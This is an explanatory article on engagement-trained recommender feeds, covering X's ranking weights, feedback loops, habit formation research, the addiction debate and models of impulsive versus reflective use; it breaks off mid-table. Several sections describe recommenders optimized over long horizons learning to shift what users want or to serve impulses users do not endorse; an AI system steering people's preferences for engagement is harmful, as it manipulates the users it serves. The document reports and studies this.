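# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems: habit formation and changes in what users want

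## How engagement-trained feeds work, and what impulse, habit and preference mean

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or songs for a particular user. Researchers built the first ones in the early 1990s to filter e-mail and news, and online shops adopted them later that decade. Most people now encounter them through the feed, the ordered stream of items they see when they open a social media app.

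Many recommenders learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour used as a training target, such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. The preferred target has changed over the years. In 2012, for example, YouTube began to favour watch time over clicks because people were clicking on videos and then abandoning them. Engagement is easy to record and, for a company that sells advertising, closely tied to revenue. People disagree about how training on engagement affects users, including whether it changes them over time. A feed that holds someone's attention tonight may leave that person with a stronger habit or different tastes next month. It may also do neither and only exploit a weakness the person already had. These cases are hard to tell apart, partly because of how the software works.

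### From a pool of candidates to a ranked feed

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version from the user's screen back to its input data. When a user opens the app, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The software finds others, from accounts the user doesn't follow, using models of the user's interests. One of these models sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Simple rules discard posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen.

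A neural network then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, one for each thing that this user might do with it, such as liking it, replying or reposting. The software combines them in a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Multipliers then adjust the result. By default, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and any reply is also reduced by 25%, so a reply from such an account keeps about 56%. Finally, the software removes posts with safety labels and mixes advertisements into the rest.

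Personalisation, meaning ranking that depends on the individual user's past behaviour, affects both the choice of candidates and the predictions. In January 2026 X replaced its prediction model with one based on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. By X's own description, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou instead uses a trained network to combine the predictions, as He (2025) describes in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*.

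A probability is a forecast that can turn out right or wrong, whereas a weight is a decision about what an action is worth to the company, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. The company can change a weight quickly. In 2023, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. The 2025 code did not include the weights, but X published a new set in August 2026, in which the reply weight had fallen to 5 and the like and repost weights were unchanged.

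To see what such a change can do, suppose the software is ranking two posts for one user. One is a question about whether carbonara should contain cream, which tends to start arguments. The other is a photograph of a finished plate. The weights below are X's, but the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
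| Question about cream | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Under the 2023 weights, the question scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.60 and ranks above the photograph. Under the 2026 weights, its score drops to 0.26 and the photograph comes first. The two posts change places when the reply weight passes 9.5, even though the user and the forecasts stay the same. Over a whole feed, the effect may be slight. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, and then switched to the 2026 weights. The new order had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one, presumably because posts that draw replies also tend to draw likes.

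Weights can also be negative. In August 2026, X set the weight for a tap on "not interested" at about −43 and for a report at −234, according to the trade outlet Social Media Today. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code by the blogger JOPR, explains that a weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will act, regardless of how many people already have. A one per cent chance of "not interested" would take 0.43 off a post's score, enough to sink either post in the right-hand column. Mick, a commentator who follows each release, wrote in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72 by early December.

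### The feedback loop

The software logs which posts it showed and what the user did. Each entry becomes a training example that records the user, the post, the moment and the response, such as replying or scrolling on. Engineers retrain the model on these examples. The retrained model then picks the next posts, which affect what users do and therefore the data used in the next round of training. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

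Users' actions change the feed at two speeds. Periodic retraining changes the model for everyone. Between retrainings, the model stays the same but takes a user's recent actions as input, so the feed can shift within one sitting. The log contains no responses to posts that nobody saw, so designers reserve some room in the feed for testing posts. JOPR found that X's August code can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place.

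Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts to measure the fast part of the loop on TikTok. One account searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5% of what it received, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

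The researchers then copied the viewing history of a cooking account onto fresh accounts, which behaved in different ways for 200 more videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos and 16% for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that marked each one "Not Interested", the share was 4.75%, which the researchers could not distinguish from that of an unpersonalised feed. In longer runs, some accounts skipped cooking videos for 200 videos and then started watching them again. In all five runs, these accounts soon received significantly more cooking videos than accounts that kept skipping.

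These accounts were scripts with no tastes, yet their feeds still filled up with cooking. A feed that narrows around a topic is therefore not evidence that anyone's wants have changed. Automated accounts cannot show the other half of the loop, which is whether a person in the same position would come to want more cooking.

### The next item or the long run

How much the loop matters depends partly on how far ahead the system optimises. Myopic optimization chooses each item for its immediate expected engagement only:

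choose the item a that maximises E[r(s, a)]

Here s is the user's present state, including tastes and habits, r is the engagement that follows when the user in that state sees item a, and E denotes the expected value. A weighted sum like X's, which counts what the user is likely to do with one post, is a rule of this sort. Long-horizon optimization chooses items for total engagement over many future steps:

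choose the policy π that maximises E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

A policy is a rule that picks an item for every state a user might be in, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later engagement count for less. Engineers usually pursue this goal through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a cumulative reward. The item shown now, a₀, helps determine s₁, the user's state when they return. The myopic formula leaves out s₁, so it gives no credit for an item's effect on the user's later state.

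Suppose one video holds a user for 60 seconds a night and doesn't change the user. Another holds the user for only 50 seconds tonight but awakens an interest that raises viewing to 65 seconds on every later night. A myopic system shows the first. With γ at 0.9, the discounted totals are 600 and 635 seconds, so a long-horizon system shows the second. It can do this without representing "changing the user", because the total already includes the later viewing that the change causes.

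Even when the ranking rule is myopic, engineers can introduce a longer horizon by keeping the versions that bring people back. He reports the success of Kuaishou's ranker as a 1.39% rise in time spent in the app and a 0.196% rise in a seven-day measure of continued use.

### Three explanations for the same click

A woman lies in bed at midnight and watches cooking videos for forty minutes. The recommender logs forty minutes of engagement, but she could have been watching out of impulse, habit or preference, among other causes.

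An impulse is a pull towards an item in the moment, which the user may not endorse on reflection. Suppose a user decides at dinner to be asleep by half past eleven. She later picks up her phone to set an alarm, sees a video of a knife cutting through a crisp crust, and the next video starts before she has decided anything. Using an app more in the moment than one wanted to in advance is a self-control problem. If impulse is the only cause, her history with the app plays no part, so the same videos would have held her just as long on her first night using it.

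It could instead be a habit, a tendency, built by repetition, for past use to raise present use, often triggered by a cue. She has done this every night since spring, and by now plugging in the phone is enough to make her open the app, before any video has had a chance to attract her. Economic models represent this accumulated past use as a habit stock, which grows with use and decays without it. In a simple version,

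Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Hₜ + xₜ

where H is the stock, x is the day's use and δ is the share that fades each day. If a tenth fades daily, a week without the app leaves a little under half. Nothing in the definition makes a habit bad. Someone who does a language lesson on the train every morning has one too, and may be glad of it.

Or she may be acting on a preference, which is what a user would rank higher in a considered choice. If she is asked on a Sunday afternoon how she would like to spend the last forty minutes of the day, and she ranks cooking videos above her novel, the feed is giving her what she wants. But the feed may also have changed what she wants. She has undergone an induced preference shift if she would have ranked the novel first a year ago and the videos the recommender showed her caused the reversal, but not if she liked cooking all along and the feed only detected it.

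Impulse, habit and preference can also act together. A person may like cooking, get into the habit of watching cooking videos every night, and stay up later than she intended on most nights. The log looks the same whichever of these explains her viewing. Each entry raises the predicted probability that she will watch the next cooking video, and the score doesn't account for why she watched. One industry insider concedes that no single signal fully captures whether a user is satisfied.

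Some signals may be more informative than others. Li and Gao divide actions on X by the effort they take, treating likes and reposts as fast reactions, and replies and quotations as slow, reflective ones. They found some support for this division. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotations on posts that linked to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% on posts that linked to high-credibility ones. But the type of action doesn't establish the motive, since an angry reply can be as impulsive as a like. The scheme also leaves out watching, which is most of what people do on a video feed. The "Not Interested" button comes closer to recording a considered judgement, but TikTok puts it behind a long press or inside the sharing menu, where Kaplan and colleagues suspect many users never find it. To separate impulse, habit and preference,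 researchers need more than activity logs. For instance, they can ask people in advance how much they want to watch, or pay them to stay away for a while.

### Four views of what feeds do to people

On the designed-habit view, companies build their products to make use automatic, through cues such as notifications and through variable rewards, whose timing or size the user cannot predict. On the exploited-impulse view, people already have weaknesses, and a system trained on engagement finds and caters to them without needing to change anyone. A third group of writers, mostly in machine learning, warns that a recommender rewarded for engagement over a long horizon will learn to change what its users want, because users with more predictable or more absorbing tastes yield more engagement. They add that this can happen without anyone intending it. Defenders of the demand view reply that recommenders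 mostly follow tastes that people already have and would pursue by other means.

They disagree first about whether use today increases use next month, and how much of any such effect comes from personalised ranking rather than from always having a phone within reach. They also disagree about whether people, on reflection, endorse the time they spend, whether companies train their recommenders over horizons long enough for the systems to be rewarded for changing users, and whether changes in ranking actually change tastes and opinions. Settling all of this would still leave open which changes in a person are wrong, since books, friends and schools also change what people want.

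## The view that feeds are designed to form habits

On the designed-habit view, a woman who opens a video app whenever she plugs in her phone is doing what the app's makers hoped she would. A product team gave her a cue, made the response easy and rewarded it at unpredictable times, and repetition turned it into a habit. This reasoning goes back to experiments on rats and pigeons, and it reached software companies as practical advice.

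Companies have a motive to follow that advice. Anderson and Wood (2020), in *Habits and the electronic herd*, compared Facebook, Twitter and Instagram between 2013 and 2019. The larger the share of Americans who used a site several times a day, the more the site earned from US advertising, with a correlation of 0.71. Revenue was lower when a larger share visited only every few weeks. A site's general popularity could explain both frequent use and higher revenue, but a company that saw this pattern would still have good reason to want daily users.

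### From Skinner's levers to Eyal's loop

In the 1930s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner built a chamber in which a hungry rat could press a lever for food. He later worked with pigeons, which pecked at a disc. With his colleague Charles Ferster he varied the rule that linked responses to food, which psychologists call a reinforcement schedule. They published the results in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). When food came after a fixed number of pecks, the pigeons tended to pause after each meal. On a variable-ratio schedule the required number varies around an average, so any peck might bring food, and the pigeons pecked fast and hardly paused. On a variable-interval schedule food becomes available after an unpredictable time, however often the animal responds, and the pigeons pecked steadily but more slowly. Animals that had received food only some of the time also kept responding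 for longer once it stopped. Skinner pointed out that gambling machines pay on a variable ratio.

Feeds combine the two variable schedules. Swiping through videos resembles a variable-ratio schedule, because each swipe is another chance of a good video. Checking for replies is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because friends answer in their own time and checking more often doesn't make them reply sooner.

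The psychologist B. J. Fogg founded a laboratory at Stanford University in the late 1990s to study how computers can change what people think and do, a field he named persuasive technology. In his behaviour model, published in 2009, a person acts when motivation, ability and a trigger coincide. Motivation and ability can make up for each other, so people will fill in a long form for something they badly want and may still tap once for something they hardly want. Designers can therefore encourage a behaviour by making it easier or by making people want it more, and making it easier usually takes less work. The model covers a single act but does not explain why anyone would repeat it.

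Nir Eyal, who had worked in video games and advertising, took up that question in *Hooked: How to Build Habit-Forming Products* (2014). He combined Fogg's model and Skinner's schedules into a four-step loop: trigger, action, variable reward and investment. At first the trigger is external, such as an alert. After enough rounds, an internal trigger, often boredom or loneliness, replaces it, and the company no longer has to prompt the user. In the investment step, the user puts something into the product, which improves the next round and sets up the next trigger. Eyal presents the loop as a way to build things that help people, and he asks designers whether they would use the product themselves and whether it improves users' lives.

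Each step has a counterpart in a feed. The woman's phone buzzes because a friend has posted (trigger). She opens the app and pulls the screen down to refresh it (action). The next item may be her brother's wedding photograph or a mattress advertisement, and she can't know which until it appears (variable reward). She follows a baker in Lyon (investment), which gives the software new posts to choose from and something to notify her about tomorrow. Personalisation adds an investment she never decides to make, because the software logs what she watches and uses one evening's cooking videos to help choose the next evening's.

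### Taking away the stopping points

Eyal's loop explains why people return to a product, while the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied why gamblers keep playing once they have started. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) draws on about fifteen years spent among machine gamblers in Las Vegas and the people who design the machines. Regular players told her about "the machine zone", a trance in which they lost track of time, money and themselves. Many played more to stay in this trance than to win, and some found a jackpot annoying because it interrupted play. The industry had made continuous play easier by replacing levers with buttons and coins with credit, so that one game followed another within seconds. Schüll argued that the compulsion arises from the interaction between player and machine, not from the player alone.

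The gamblers she describes don't fit neatly into the comparison with Skinner's pigeons. If they want to be in the zone, playing without interruption matters at least as much as the pattern of payouts.

Feeds offer that continuation through infinite scroll, which loads more posts before the user reaches the end, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. The designer Aza Raskin, who devised infinite scroll in 2006, has since said he regrets it. Anderson and Wood point out that video game makers can split a game into chapters to give players a natural place to stop, whereas Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and Tumblr all adopted endless feeds. Facebook had added autoplay to all its videos by December 2013. In Fogg's terms, such features shift the effort from continuing, which takes a click on a site with numbered pages, to stopping.

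### Why an unpredictable reward keeps teaching

Writers who compare feeds to slot machines often appeal to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward the learner expected. In the simplest model, the learner revises its expectation after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r is the reward that arrives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that their firing changes much as this error does. The neurons fire more when juice comes unexpectedly, show no extra response when the animal has learned to expect it, and briefly stop firing when expected juice doesn't come.

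Suppose a reward of 1 arrives every time, V starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first three errors are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. After 22 rewards the error is below 0.1, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Now suppose the reward arrives with probability 0.25. V rises until it hovers around 0.25. From then on, a reward gives an error of about 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and no reward gives an error of about 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These errors continue however long the learner goes on, so in this model a good video that comes up one time in four is still a surprise after a year.

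This does not mean that people will use an unpredictable feed more. Once the expectation V reaches 0.25, the errors average out, since 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) = 0, and V stops rising. A learner that simply chose the option with the higher V would prefer the certain reward, worth 1, to the uncertain one, worth 0.25. In a model of drug addiction that the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed in 2004, by contrast, the drug produces a positive error every time, whatever the user expects, so its value rises without limit.

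Explaining heavier use by prediction errors requires a further assumption, perhaps that surprises strengthen the link between cue and response more than disappointments weaken it. Anderson and Wood cite laboratory experiments in which habits formed more readily when rewards were intermittent and less expected. The arithmetic gives firmer support to a narrower claim about quitting. With a one-in-four chance of reward, ten misses in a row happen by luck about 6% of the time, so a dull stretch is weak evidence that the feed has got worse. If rewards were guaranteed, a single miss would show that something had changed.

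The comparison with a slot machine also doesn't fit well with how recommenders work. Casinos fix the odds on their machines, whereas a ranker like X's puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first, so better predictions mean more hits. If a user's hit rate rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the surprise at each hit shrinks from +0.75 to +0.1. Better ranking makes the feed more rewarding and, at that hit rate, more predictable. Some of the variability in a feed may therefore be an unplanned result of imperfect predictions.

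### What likes do to people who post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people on social media learn from rewards as Skinner's animals did. They treated a post as a press of the lever and the likes it received as the food. In their model, a person chooses how long to wait, τ, before posting again, and learns from the error

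δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

R is the number of likes on the post, and C is how much effort posting takes that person. The effort counts for more when posts come in quick succession. R̄ is the average reward the person has come to expect, so R̄τ is what they give up by waiting. After each post, R̄ changes by αδ, just as V did above. When R̄ is high, the person gives up more by waiting, and the model predicts shorter gaps between posts.

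The researchers fitted the model to 851,946 posts by 2,039 Instagram users. It explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of users. When a user's average reward (R̄) was high, the gap before the next post was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter than when it was low. On three web forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, the differences were 8%, 16% and 18%. The researchers inferred R̄ partly from the posting times it is meant to explain, so they also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Posts received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. Gaps between posts were about 11% longer in the half with fewer likes.

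So likes do affect how soon people post, but not by much. Whether this amounts to habit depends on the definition. Psychologists such as Anderson and Wood define habit more strictly than economists do, as a learned association between a cue and a response that is strong enough for the cue to trigger the response with little input from what the person currently wants. By this definition, someone posting from habit should keep posting regardless of likes, so a person who posts more when likes are plentiful and less when they are scarce is still responding to the reward.

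Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, tested whether habitual posters are indifferent to feedback. They first went back to the Instagram data and found that likes led infrequent posters to post again sooner but had little effect on frequent ones. Because frequent posters have short gaps between posts by definition, the researchers then followed 121 Facebook users for a week, with assistants checking for reactions about every 15 minutes from 8 am to 11 pm. Participants also rated how far they posted "automatically" or "without thinking". Those with weak habits posted again sooner after a post that drew more positive reactions. Those with strong habits did not, although they cared about feedback at least as much and expected it to make them post more. When the researchers measured habit by past posting frequency instead, the effect of reactions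 on infrequent posters was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

If cues rather than rewards sustain habitual posting, a change of cues should disrupt it. On 20 April 2007, Facebook gave friends' posts more prominence and added a line with the user's name and a blank to fill in. Anderson and Wood compared the month before with the month after for 5,319 users. Their estimates imply that the gaps between posts shortened by about 10% for people who had been posting weekly and lengthened by about 43% for those who had been posting daily. The daily posters returned to their old pace over the following months. The study had no comparison group, and many Facebook users at the time were students with exams in those weeks, which might have slowed the most frequent posters most. But Anderson and Wood had already found the same pattern around a redesign in July 2008, outside term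 time, when users who had posted more than 95 times in the previous six months slowed down and the rest sped up.

These results fit the designed-habit view, but variable rewards seem to matter most while a person is taking up an app, and familiar cues matter more later on. Not every cue builds a habit, and notifications seem better at triggering habits than at creating them. In a four-week experiment that Anderson and Wood describe, reminders increased the use of an app without making it more automatic, whereas tying use to an event such as the end of lunch did make it automatic. In another study, push notifications brought people back more often if they already had the habit.

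A habit can override what a person cares about. Researchers sent students a friend request from a fake Facebook profile and, two weeks later, a request for personal information. Habitual users were deceived more often than others, even when they were highly concerned about their privacy.

### From posting to scrolling

All the experiments on likes concern people who post, but people mainly watch the feed. A like is public approval from another person for something the user made, whereas a recommended video is chosen by software, usually comes from a stranger's account, and takes no effort to receive. The recommender affects likes only indirectly, by deciding how many people see a post. None of these studies changed the order of anyone's feed, so they don't show whether ranked items train viewers the way likes train posters.

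Anderson and Wood infer that feeds form habits. Scrolling mixes posts a user will enjoy with less rewarding ones, and the reward comes immediately. Timing supports the inference, because dopamine affects learning for a few seconds at most. This fits a swipe and the video that follows it better than a post and the likes that arrive over an afternoon. The dissertation *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* studies X and attributes both frequent scrolling and frequent posting to habit. Field experiments that pay people to use social media less, or that switch off personalisation, test the feed itself more directly.

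### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Popular versions of the view go further and call feeds addictive. Some of the strongest objections come from Anderson and Wood, who think that most heavy use is habit. They later surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram (summarised in Nature Asia's *Psychology*, 2025). About 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, such as craving or withdrawal. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage people to mistake habit for addiction. By their count, 4,383 US news articles mentioned "social media addiction" over three years, and 50 mentioned "social media habit".

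The addiction label may also do harm. Anderson and Wood prompted some of another 824 users to think of their use as an addiction, and those users felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson argues that people make better choices when they think of their use as a habit.

*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) tested in the laboratory whether social media use resembles drug addiction. People with an addiction typically want the drug more and more without liking it more, and they keep seeking it after it loses its value. In one experiment, 95 young adults chose how much effort to put into earning time on TikTok or on Netflix. They were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix, and they enjoyed TikTok less. This comparison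 is limited because Netflix also personalises its suggestions and plays the next episode automatically.

A second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. All of them worked to watch ordinary TikTok and a version in greyscale with the sound off. Participants enjoyed the altered version much less, and those who felt addicted were no more likely than the others to keep working for it. Across the whole sample, however, general willingness to make an effort, which the researchers estimated separately from sensitivity to the reward, did not fall. Carrying on after a reward has lost its value is a classic laboratory sign of habit, so this result is compatible with the view that Anderson and Wood defend. It could also mean that the measure was not sensitive enough to detect the change.

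Anderson and Wood's survey of Instagram users covered only adults, with an average age of 44, as Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist in Madrid, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). She does not dispute the result, but she would like to see the survey repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón, who researches psychology and technology at San Pablo CEU University, comes closer to defending the word "addiction". She likens the symptoms of social media addiction to those of drug addiction and reports very serious cases in clinical practice, including children who are failing at school. She adds that patients rarely come in because of Instagram itself and usually have another condition as well. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises social media addiction, so clinicians rely on questionnaires and have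 no agreed line between heavy use and illness. Rincón would base the distinction on whether a person needs to use social media. She considers scrolling in bed every night a habit, but sees becoming irritable on a night without it as a warning sign. Even a low rate could matter, because if the 2% held for a platform with a billion users, it would mean 20 million people.

Whether people call their use an addiction or a habit affects how they try to cut down. "Addiction" suggests abstinence and treatment, while "habit" suggests changing the cues, for instance by silencing notifications or leaving the phone in another room. Martín-María also lists switching the screen to greyscale as a recommended step. In the TikTok experiment, people enjoyed the videos less when they played in greyscale without sound, but were just as willing to work for them.

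## The view that feeds exploit impulses people already have

On the exploited-impulse view, a recommender trained on engagement can serve the short-term impulses people already have at the expense of their longer-term aims. This can happen without the changes in the user that the designed-habit view attributes to repeated use.

People gave in to such impulses before feeds existed. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) cite research on a DVD rental service whose customers ordered highbrow films and then put off watching them. One of the paper's three co-authors chose the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

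*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this view into a mathematical model. It starts with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, which the host then refills. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The model assumes that the company behind a feed, like this host, wants only to make its users happy. Whatever goes wrong in the model therefore comes from mistaking behaviour for preference. A company that also wants advertising revenue would have a further reason to keep supplying whatever users consume.

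### Who opens the app and who keeps scrolling

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. System 1, the impulsive self, reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2, the reflective self, looks ahead, and the researchers treat its interests as the user's real ones.

The reflective self decides whether to open the app. The user then sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to close the app.

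At first, each item is worth v on average to the reflective self. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to her. With each item she also gives up W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, such as sleeping. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

A session therefore has two phases. While she still wants to watch, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases gives

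items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

If the net value is negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the app. The company can record the number of items but not the net value. If v is greater than W, a larger span raises both, so longer sessions mean a happier user. Greater moreishness also lengthens sessions, but it lowers the net value.

### When longer sessions are worth less

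Suppose each cooking video is worth 3 to the woman who watches them in bed while she still wants to watch, it displaces sleep worth 1, and she has an even chance of having had enough after each one (v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5). She wants two videos on average, for a net value of 4. Only moreishness changes in the table.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
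| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Suppose the company starts to favour videos that end just as the next dish goes into the oven, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Her sessions lengthen from three videos to five, but she gets nothing from the two extra videos and loses sleep watching each one, so the net value falls from 3 to 1. A company that tested this change on a random group of users would count the longer sessions as a success and adopt it. It could keep raising p until it reached 0.8, when she would be watching six videos a night. Beyond that point the app's net value to her is negative, and she stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

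Session length alone can't show which kind of change happened. Starting from the first row, the company could double her sessions to four videos either by raising the span to 0.75, which would double the net value to 8, or by raising moreishness to two thirds, which would halve the net value to 2.

Making videos more moreish isn't always worse, because more gripping videos may also be better. If each video is worth 3 + 2p, the net value rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.88, when she watches between nine and ten videos a night and gains nothing overall.

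Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must be either more moreish or longer in span and lower in value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second case doesn't involve impulse. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

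The number of suggestions an app shows also affects how often people act on impulse. If each thumbnail on a page has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive self, a page of ten has an 89% chance. More suggestions also give the reflective self more to choose from, so some choice is good for the user. But a company that sets the number to maximise engagement will tend to show more than is best for the user.

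### Evidence that feeds learn reactions users don't endorse

*The Inversion Problem* (2023), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Raghavan and the economist Jens Ludwig, describes an audit of two Facebook recommenders. The main feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower in the United States, and ranked posts from Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. This held even after the auditors allowed for users' interest in what their friends had posted. When asked which posts they would like to see, users valued friends inside and outside their own group equally. "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, did not show the same bias.

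Their proposed explanation is that people scroll automatically but choose friends with more thought, so a recommender trained on scrolling picks up biases that users would reject on reflection. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased. Even if users hid their real preferences from the auditors, that would not explain why the two recommenders differed. The audit supports the claim that engagement data can misrepresent what users prefer on reflection, though it concerns whose posts people see and not how long they stay. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) extends the claim to engagement data in general, which it describes as weighted towards fast, emotional reactions.

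A company could check for moreishness by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if q is greater than p, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, because long sessions happen mostly when the user wanted a lot of content. If p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls. The company could also suggest a break during the session, which gives users a chance to decide reflectively whether to continue. If many people leave at that point, they had probably been staying on impulse.

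### Inferring value from return visits

In this model, session length mixes the decisions of both selves, but the reflective self alone decides whether to open the app. Visits should therefore be a better guide to value than time spent. Four researchers at Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, designed a recommender around this idea, although they allow that impulse can bring people back too. They describe the rate at which a user opens the app at time t as

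λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is a base rate, and the sum runs over the times t′ of the user's past visits. Each visit makes another more likely for a while, by an amount that depends on how strongly the items shown appealed to impulse (a₁) and how much reflective value they had (a₂). The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how fast the effects of impulse appeal and reflective value fade.

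The method requires β₁ to be larger than β₂, meaning that the pull of a merely moreish session must fade faster than that of a valuable one. In most of their simulations, the researchers set the rates at 4 and 1. If the unit of time is a day, 2% of the impulsive effect and 37% of the reflective effect remain a day after a visit. The software can then estimate the user's impulsive and reflective tastes by comparing items that precede a brief burst of visits with items that precede a lasting rise. It ranks items by the reflective tastes only. It does not simply reward items that bring people back, because moreish items can do that too.

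With simulated users, the recommender achieved the highest value possible, while one that ranked by both sets of tastes together achieved little more than half as much once the two sets conflicted even slightly. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the equation assumes. In the test that varied the fading rates, the software also learned from about a million visits by a single user, which would take someone who opened an app 20 times a day about 140 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if their tastes really are similar. When the two fading rates were equal, the software could not distinguish the two sets of tastes.

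Habit causes a more basic problem. If moreish videos leave behind a habit that takes weeks to fade, their effect on visits is lasting, and the software would attribute reflective value to the videos. If the habit no longer depends on what the app shows, and plugging in the phone is enough to trigger it, the visits are weak evidence of any kind of value. Anderson and Wood's finding that people with strong posting habits hardly responded to feedback suggests that such users exist. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model and acknowledge that people may keep returning to an app that doesn't serve their goals. They still expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, because other research has found that people tend to stay with services they find useful.

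Return visits may show that newer users value the app, since they haven't yet had time to form a habit. For someone who has opened it every night since spring, a return visit could reflect either value or habit. People can also value the app without returning soon. Someone who finds a good recipe on Monday may have no reason to come back before the weekend.

### Steering a feed, or designing around temptation

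Users could try to correct software that misreads them by changing what they do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what this would take. It extends the model so that the reflective self decides whether to accept each suggestion, and the impulsive self determines how long the user then stays.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to ten songs in a row whenever she accepts the singer, and to four whenever she accepts calm music. A service that maximises listening will offer her the singer unless she refuses often enough. If she always accepts calm music, she has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time to be offered calm music instead, because suggesting the singer then leads to fewer than four songs on average.

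A user who refuses a suggestion gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up with whatever holds them longest. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else for the user, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. TikTok's "Not Interested" button works much like this, and in the experiment with automated accounts it removed cooking videos far more effectively than skipping them did. But Shirali's results are purely theoretical and assume that the software already knows how each type of user behaves.

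Anwar and colleagues consider what a well-meaning designer should do. They give each item two scores, one for enrichment (what the user really wants from it) and one for temptation, and assume that people choose by a weighted average of the two. In an example with invented scores, enrichment counts for a quarter and temptation for three quarters, and the user could also leave the app to gamble online.

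| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
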